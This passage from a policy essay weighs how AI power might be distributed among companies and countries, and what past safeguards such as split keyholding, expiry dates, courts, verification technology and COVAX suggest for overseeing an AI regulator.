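Altman and Brockman argue that competition between companies drives progress and "helps prevent a concentration of power". OpenAI likewise believes that a future with broadly distributed power is safer. In August Altman said he feared that a handful of companies or people would control AI (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered…*, 2026). In his September reply to Amodei, he repeated the warning and supported independent auditors and shared standards (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). OpenAI's later proposal for common limits is compatible with these views if companies compete freely below the limits.

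Competition restrains a company that might otherwise dominate AI, because customers can leave and rivals have a strong incentive to expose a hidden flaw in its models. But competition can't stop one company from getting far ahead if AI research begins to speed itself up, and it does little to restrain a government, as the Pentagon dispute showed. Competition between states may make takeovers easier, because leaders can claim that any check on their use of AI helps the enemy.

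### Countries outside the United States and China

Only the multi-sovereign system would give most countries much say. The United States has mainly offered them products. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy chief, told governments at a summit in India that they could have AI "within your borders, under your control" by adopting American technology. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* summarises the idea behind the export programme as "American companies build the AI stack, you buy it, and it's yours".

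The June order against Anthropic showed how quickly Washington could cut off foreign customers of American AI. A country with its own chips and a copy of a model's weights is much less exposed to such an order than one that rents access. But it would be exposed again if its chips needed an operating licence from Washington.

International standards might do little to change this. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, proposes that national and international standards complement each other, and has a section headed "The United States should lead". Company promises can also favour Americans. Fudan University notes that Anthropic's two conditions for military use mainly protect the American public and leave foreign military and intelligence operations largely unrestricted.

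Some smaller countries have considerable leverage. The Netherlands could refuse to sell chipmaking machines, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. If the United States and China needed their help to enforce a limit, these smaller countries could ask for a vote on the council in return. Kenya has no such leverage, so under MIRI's agreement it would depend on the goodwill of the United States and China. Under the multi-sovereign strategy, it would at least have a vote on switching off the chips.

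### Safeguards against abuse

Governments and other institutions have tried versions of most of the safeguards that people propose for AI monitoring, usually in other fields.

| Safeguard | Where people have tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Split authority | Master key for internet addresses, since 2010 | Works routinely, with much less at stake |
| Expiry dates | US power to demand business records, 2001–2020 | Congress renewed it repeatedly |
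| Courts | The same US power | A secret court approved mass collection, and an open court ruled against it |
| Public reporting | METR's reports on AI companies, 2026 | Useful findings, but heavy redactions in one important report |
| Checks that reveal little | US, Russian and IAEA work on nuclear warheads, 1996–2002 | Prototypes, but no inspections |
| Shared benefits | Covid vaccines through COVAX, 2021 | Less than half the target by the deadline |

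The internet's master key is the closest working example of split authority. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, keeps the key at two guarded sites. Its staff can use the key only if at least three of the seven volunteers assigned to a site take part. In April 2020, when the pandemic prevented travel, several volunteers sent their physical keys to ICANN's staff instead. That was probably sensible, but it gave one organisation a power that the rules had deliberately divided. An AI agency would face the same temptation in an emergency, so it should decide in advance, in its rules, who can replace an absent keyholder.

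American surveillance law shows how expiry dates and courts can both fail to limit a government power. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress gave investigators a broad power to demand business records, with an expiry date that it then repeatedly extended. From 2006 the National Security Agency used the power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, with the approval of a secret court that normally heard only the government's side. A leak revealed this to the public in 2013. An ordinary appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law did not allow the programme, Congress ended bulk collection the next month, and the power lapsed in 2020. The expiry dates gave Congress several chances to stop the programme, but they made little difference until the public knew about it.

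An AI regulator with an expiry date would therefore also need to report publicly on how it used its powers, and anyone it targets would need to be able to challenge it in open court. Companies can already sue over some decisions, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's designation, but an export control order like the one in June would be much harder to challenge.

Checks that reveal little would protect companies and citizens from the inspectors. American, Russian and IAEA specialists built equipment that could confirm that a container held weapons plutonium by showing only a green or red light, though governments never used it for inspections. A trusted cluster would do something similar for AI, and the British pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined is a small start. A classifier that reads every user's conversations would be far more useful to secret police than a meter that reports only "training"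 or "inference".

Sharing the benefits gives weaker countries a reason to accept limits and makes it harder for a leader to keep most of the gains. COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022. This was partly because rich countries had bought much of the early supply and India had suspended exports. A promise of computing time could fail in the same way if the chips stayed in the United States and China. Members would have a stronger claim if some of the chips, and copies of the approved models, were on their territory before a shortage began.
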